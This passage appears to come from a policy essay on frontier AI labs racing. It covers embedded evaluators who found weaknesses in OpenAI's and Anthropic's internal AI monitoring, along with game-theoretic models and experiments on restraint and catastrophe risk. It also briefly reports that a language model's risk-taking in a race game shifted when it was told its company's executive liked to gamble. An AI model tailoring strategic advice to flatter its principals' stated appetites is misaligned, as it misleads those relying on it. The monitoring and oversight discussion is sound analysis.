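So far, embedded evaluators have published little that a rival could use. In the first trial, from July 21 to August 11, METR and the research group Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and required them to use its computers and leave them in the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External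 evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

METR has spent three weeks testing the internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and found weaknesses at each. A competitor could have guessed this, and it can't tell from the results whose monitoring is better.

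METR's November report on Anthropic is much longer, but it measures how fast Anthropic is progressing, not how safe the company is. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in full, McCandlish said this work was separate from the company's promise to host embedded evaluators. By early November, METR had published nothing from the researchers it embedded at Anthropic in October.

There may also be too few evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but Business Standard reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. If METR has to choose, it would learn more about which labs are safer by sending two researchers to each of five labs than by sending ten to Anthropic.

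### How large a difference the evidence supports

The case that some labs are safer than others is strongest when the top three are compared with xAI or DeepSeek. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for more dangers, give more outsiders access and publish more of what they find. One of them could reasonably think that xAI is at least twice as likely to lose control of an AGI. But nobody can derive a figure like that from the index, because no one knows how much a better grade lowers the chance of disaster.

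The evidence doesn't settle the order of the top three labs. Anthropic has the best grade by a small margin and publishes the most about its own failures. OpenAI had the worst accident but also the best-behaved model in 2025 and the best grade for risk assessment. Coxon, who worked at both companies, thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes better, but he resigned anyway.

A fair-minded person at Anthropic could conclude from this evidence that the company is somewhat safer than OpenAI. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent for Anthropic and 13 percent for OpenAI, then by the calculation Anthropic should hold its pace. No published evidence supports a gap wide enough to change that answer.

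A lab's staff know things that the public doesn't. Many people at Anthropic used to work at OpenAI, and some left because of what they saw there. But what they saw in 2020 is a poor guide to OpenAI in 2026, and recent arrivals are mostly people who preferred Anthropic.

A lab like Anthropic therefore has better evidence for fearing xAI or DeepSeek than for fearing OpenAI or Google. Yet OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor, and Alberto thinks the companies trailing those two are unlikely to catch up. xAI could still do so, since its parent company owns the world's largest AI data centre. But a lab that only needs to stay ahead of xAI can probably go more slowly than one trying to beat OpenAI.

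## What one lab's restraint achieves, and whether rivals follow

A lab that slows down on its own reduces the danger from its own systems. Its effect on the danger from other labs' systems depends on whether rivals slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take advantage. The worked calculation assumed a reaction. Several recent economic models are attempts to derive one, two experiments have recorded how players behave in a simplified race, and since November 2026 there has been a real delay to observe.

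### A race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

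Spending less on research delays a lab only slightly, because research has diminishing returns and every lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. If all the labs halve their research share from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period grows only from 18 months to 22.

A lab creates danger both by having a powerful model and by training a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs.

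Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would arrive. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The "value of a month" is the total amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. That value is 8.3 percent when every lab spends half its computing power on research.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early makes a lab more likely to win it. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

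Suppose somebody could set a single research share for all three labs and wanted what was best for them as a group. Each month of delay would cost the group 0.25 percent because profits would arrive later, but the group would not lose the prize, since one of the three wins it anyway. So the group would keep slowing down until another month of delay removed less than 0.25 percent of hazard.

A lab that decides alone stops delaying much sooner than the group would. Its delay removes only its own third of the hazard, so a month of delay has to remove three times as much to be worthwhile, or 0.75 percent. The lab also loses some of its chance of the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points to the required reduction. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if that removes about 8.3 percent of hazard, 33 times what the group would require.

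In the main example, racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they spend 0.06 percent and finish in 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Even with a research share of 0.06 percent, each lab ends up using more computing power for research than it owned in total at the start, because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. This is hard to believe, since real labs would struggle to pay for that growth with hardly any new models to sell. A shared rule that is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year is more realistic. The best such rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47 percent risk.

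### When only one lab slows down

The next table shows what happens in Gan's model if one lab cuts its research share and the other two respond in their own best interest. The last column follows from the model's formulas.

| First lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | First lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
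| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A lab that almost stops achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Most of that comes from removing its own share of the danger. If the rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. They do slow down slightly, finishing about two months later than before, because with one competitor gone each already has nearly an even chance of winning, and a further head start is worth less.

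The lab that almost stops is also about a fifth worse off by its own reckoning, while its rivals are more than twice as well off, because they are more likely to survive and to win. If all three labs stopped together, each would be more than three times as well off as when racing. So each lab would most like the other two to stop.

A lab loses much less from milder restraint. If it cuts its research share to 10 percent, it loses almost nothing by its own reckoning, because its better chance of survival nearly makes up for its lower chance of building AGI first. The loss is small because any lab already going at the speed that suits it best loses very little by going a bit slower, while everyone else gains.

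In this model, a six-week delay like Anthropic's, if it came during the takeoff, would lower a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to about 31 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 percent. If all three labs delayed by six weeks, the risk would fall to about 72 percent.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent risk and the 18 months are judgments that Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan also assumes the racing labs' speed, with half their computing power spent on research, and then works out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for them to choose this. The model therefore offers an explanation of why labs would race that fast, but not evidence that real labs do.

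If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best common rule leaves a risk of 3.8 percent. The labs spend 0.72 percent on research, which by the model's formula makes the takeoff period about 48 months. The rule still removes most of the danger, but it cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab's hurdle for accepting delay also falls, from 33 times the group's to about seven times.

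The main reason for racing changes as well. At 75 percent, competition for the prize accounts for about two-thirds of the extra risk from racing. At 25 percent it accounts for 44 percent, and most of the extra risk comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate should therefore give more weight to holding labs responsible for the risks they impose, relative to how much the winner gets.

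Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. Because the accord sets no speed limit, each lab would gain as much from speeding up as it did before, and the race wouldn't slow. Even if audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs would feel safer and raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would still be about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4 percent. The model may understate the accord's benefit, because it leaves out the most useful thing an auditor could do, which is to catch a dangerous AI system before the lab uses it.

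Gan finds that if every lab published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule, which contradicts what OpenAI's founders came to believe about openness. But Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals, so Sutskever's worry about helping somebody unscrupulous still seems the better guide to policy.

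### Slowing down without an agreement

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can react to the other.

Safety knowledge in this model advances at a steady speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is no further along than safety is. Beyond that point a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the rate of disaster that the firms would face if they raced, averaged in a way that reflects how much they care about the future. There are three cases:

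- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep to the speed of safety.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the speed of safety is stable and permanent racing is not.

The two thresholds are what a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but suffers less harm from its rival's growth, so the net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer to race. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses the full (1 − g)α, so it slows down alone only if the danger exceeds that larger amount. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and a slow firm advances at half of top speed (g = 0.5), the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

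In the middle case, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is exactly as far along as is safe, and the follower is some way behind. If the leader slows down, the follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up, then either slows down too or carries on. By the paper's formulas, slowing down leaves the leader about 7 percent better off than racing if the follower also slows down, and 1.5 percent worse off if it doesn't. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the follower will join it is more than about one in six.

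This is encouraging for a lab like Anthropic, though the numbers are only illustrative. It also means that a rival that keeps racing after the leader slows down may still cooperate once it has caught up. Nobody can tell whether it will until the two are level.

This works only if the leader gives up its lead, which Amodei has not offered to do in full. Restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, the labs are more patient, and safety research progresses faster. A lab that publishes a useful safety method may therefore help its rivals slow down as well as making their models safer.

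Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle case, restraint may survive only if firms deploy models soon enough after building them. So a lab that holds back a strong model as a precaution may make restraint harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem by reporting on the models a lab hasn't released.

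In the 2013 race model, by contrast, labs took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities, but those labs act only once. Here labs act repeatedly, so they can use the information to catch a rival that speeds up, and the threat of being caught deters cheating.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, analyzes when two firms will stop development for good. In its model, only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep selling what it has. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, where the danger is great enough that even a firm developing alone would want to stop. Either firm can therefore stop first, confident that the other will follow.

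If a firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the rival pulls ahead while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster, even though each would prefer that both stop.

The firms may also suspect that their rival will never stop. In one example, take the unit of time to be a year, so that continued racing leads to disaster after a year on average. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. What happens depends on how long the news takes:

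| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What firms that are willing to stop can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Stop together, if each expects the other to |
| About 7 to 28 months | Nothing: both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | One can stop first and the other follow |

In the middle row, better information makes the outcome worse. When news that a rival has stopped arrives very slowly, a firm gains little by waiting for proof, so it may as well stop on trust. When the news is somewhat faster, waiting becomes tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Only fast news makes it worthwhile to stop first. On these numbers, an annual audit might be worse than no audit, while evaluators who report within weeks would help. Real labs can restart after stopping, which Fudenberg and Koh expect to change the results. The threat to restart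 could help two labs stop early or keep them racing for longer.

### A disaster too large to matter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that the threat of a larger disaster does nothing to deter a race. Suppose an AGI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and costs 1 to deploy. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and otherwise causes a disaster that does 100 in damage to each competitor.

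The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. The other competitor gets none of the benefit but faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects −20. Each would therefore rather be first, even though the first to deploy expects a loss. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the figures are −193 and −200. Deploying first is still better by 7, because the disaster harms both competitors equally, whoever deploys. The paper calls the situation in which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

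A competitor has more reason to deploy first if it thinks it is safer than its rival. If it gives the rival's AGI only a 70 percent chance of being safe, coming second is worth −30, and deploying first is better by 17. If a disaster is valued at −1,000, that advantage rises to 107. So among people who trust themselves more than their rivals, those most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. The evidence above on the labs' safety gives the leading three little basis for that much confidence.

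But the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither competitor deploys, which is worth 0 to both. The paper assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if you don't. That could be true in the last days before a deployment, but it poorly describes a lab deciding how fast to train its next model, since going slower might reduce the total danger and influence its rivals.

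The paper also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. That prediction looks too strong, because the lab heads called for a slower pace after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later delayed a training run.

One of the paper's remedies is to share the benefit with the loser. In the example, neither competitor would gain by rushing if the loser received more than about 44 percent. The other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, which would stop the disaster from cancelling out.

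### Why the models disagree

| Model | Does more danger slow the race? | What does one lab's restraint do? |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Yes, but each lab counts only its own share | Reduces its own danger and slows rivals slightly |
| Fudenberg and Koh, speed can change | Yes, past a threshold | Can lead to joint restraint once the rival catches up |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is final | Yes, if firms trust and can see each other | Works if the rival hears of it soon enough |
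| *Strategic Preemption* | No | Lets the rival deploy first |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about two questions. The first is whether a lab's own haste adds to the total danger. If it does, the lab has some reason to slow down even if no other lab does, but it has none if a rival will cause the same disaster anyway. The second is whether rivals can see restraint and respond to it. If they can, one lab's delay may change what the others want to do.

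The models also differ on whether competition makes restraint harder. In Gan's model, labs race harder when the contest rewards speed more. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms find it easier to slow down when each one's progress hurts the other more, because both then gain less by racing together. Gan's labs compete for a fixed prize, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms create new profits as they advance. Real labs do both, so nobody can say from theory alone whether fiercer competition between Anthropic and OpenAI would make restraint harder.

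### People in a laboratory race

Theory assumes that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how pairs of people behaved in a simple race.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also brought a larger immediate reward, 2.4 rather than 1.0 against a Safe rival and 2.0 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and the players shared it if they were level.

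The winner, but not the loser, could still lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

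The rules help explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. A player who plays Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of losing it even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. So nearly everyone has a reason to play Unsafe at least a little more than the other player.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Most clearly, players copied their opponents. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

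The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead took fewer risks if both players had just played Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

The copying result gives a careful lab some hope, because rivals can copy restraint as well as recklessness. But unlike labs, players in the game saw each other's moves after every round. A reckless winner also ruined only itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when one player's mistake destroys everyone, which is the central feature of the models above.

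### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 recorded players from each of seven models with 340 of the human players over the first five rounds.

People played Safe 44 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 83 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent, Claude Opus 5 67 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 46 percent. The three Gemini models played Safe least often, between 17 and 27 percent of the time. Most of the models also behaved much more uniformly than people did.

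A model could come close to the human average without playing like a person. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the best predictor of the next choice was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

These figures are not a reliable safety ranking of the companies, because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words. Some of the seven models may have understood the game much better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

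GPT-5-nano's willingness to take risks also depended on its instructions. In races with three to five players, it took risks 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the researchers told it that its company's executive was very willing to gamble, it took more risks when leading than when last. A lab that asked a model for strategic advice could therefore get different answers depending on how the lab described itself.

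### What the labs' own rules allow

The leading labs' safety policies also contain something like a rule for following less cautious rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

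Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It says Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, because the measures protect society only if everyone takes them.

Both clauses let a company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can go, because it must stay safer than its worst competitor. Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments sometimes require it to do more when a rival becomes more careful, but neither clause does this. The two clauses also cover safeguards, not speed, so a rival that delays a training run doesn't trigger them.

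### What rivals have done so far

Rivals have followed Anthropic most readily when doing so delayed them little. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks, and Altman agreed to embedded evaluators, but neither step required a lab to give up its place in the race.

The evidence on speed is less encouraging. Anthropic seems to have lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos, so its rivals evidently did not slow down by as much. OpenAI did delay GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests, but it did so because of what it had found in its own model, so the delay is weak evidence that it was imitating Anthropic.

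Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO* cites a Reuters report, from soon after the September essay, that Anthropic was considering a new model to keep up with Astra and was assessing the model's safety as part of the decision. Astra accounted for roughly 13 percent of business spending on AI in data from the expenses company Ramp, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, spending on OpenAI's models had overtaken spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Anthropic had asked everyone to slow down, but within days it was reacting to a rival, much as the players in the experiment did.

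It is too early to know whether other labs will follow the November delay. Amodei announced it only on November 30, and a rival could postpone a training run without telling anyone. Google was not holding back its products that autumn, when it released a series of Gemini 4 models, but it must have trained them before it could react to the announcement. OpenAI published a defence of competition on the same day as Amodei's essay, but in it neither promised nor refused to delay.

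If Fudenberg and Koh are right about how restraint spreads, rivals would keep going for now even if they meant to slow down later. What a rival does once it believes it has caught up with Anthropic will be better evidence of whether it means to slow down. Evaluators working inside both companies would be the first outsiders to see this.

Investors may be more relaxed about the race than the labs are. Mint reports that they expect the leading companies to change places often as new models appear. If they are right, a lab loses less by releasing a model late than it would in a winner-takes-all race, and labs that believed this would race less. In Gan's main example, halving the importance of a head start cuts the racing labs' research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.
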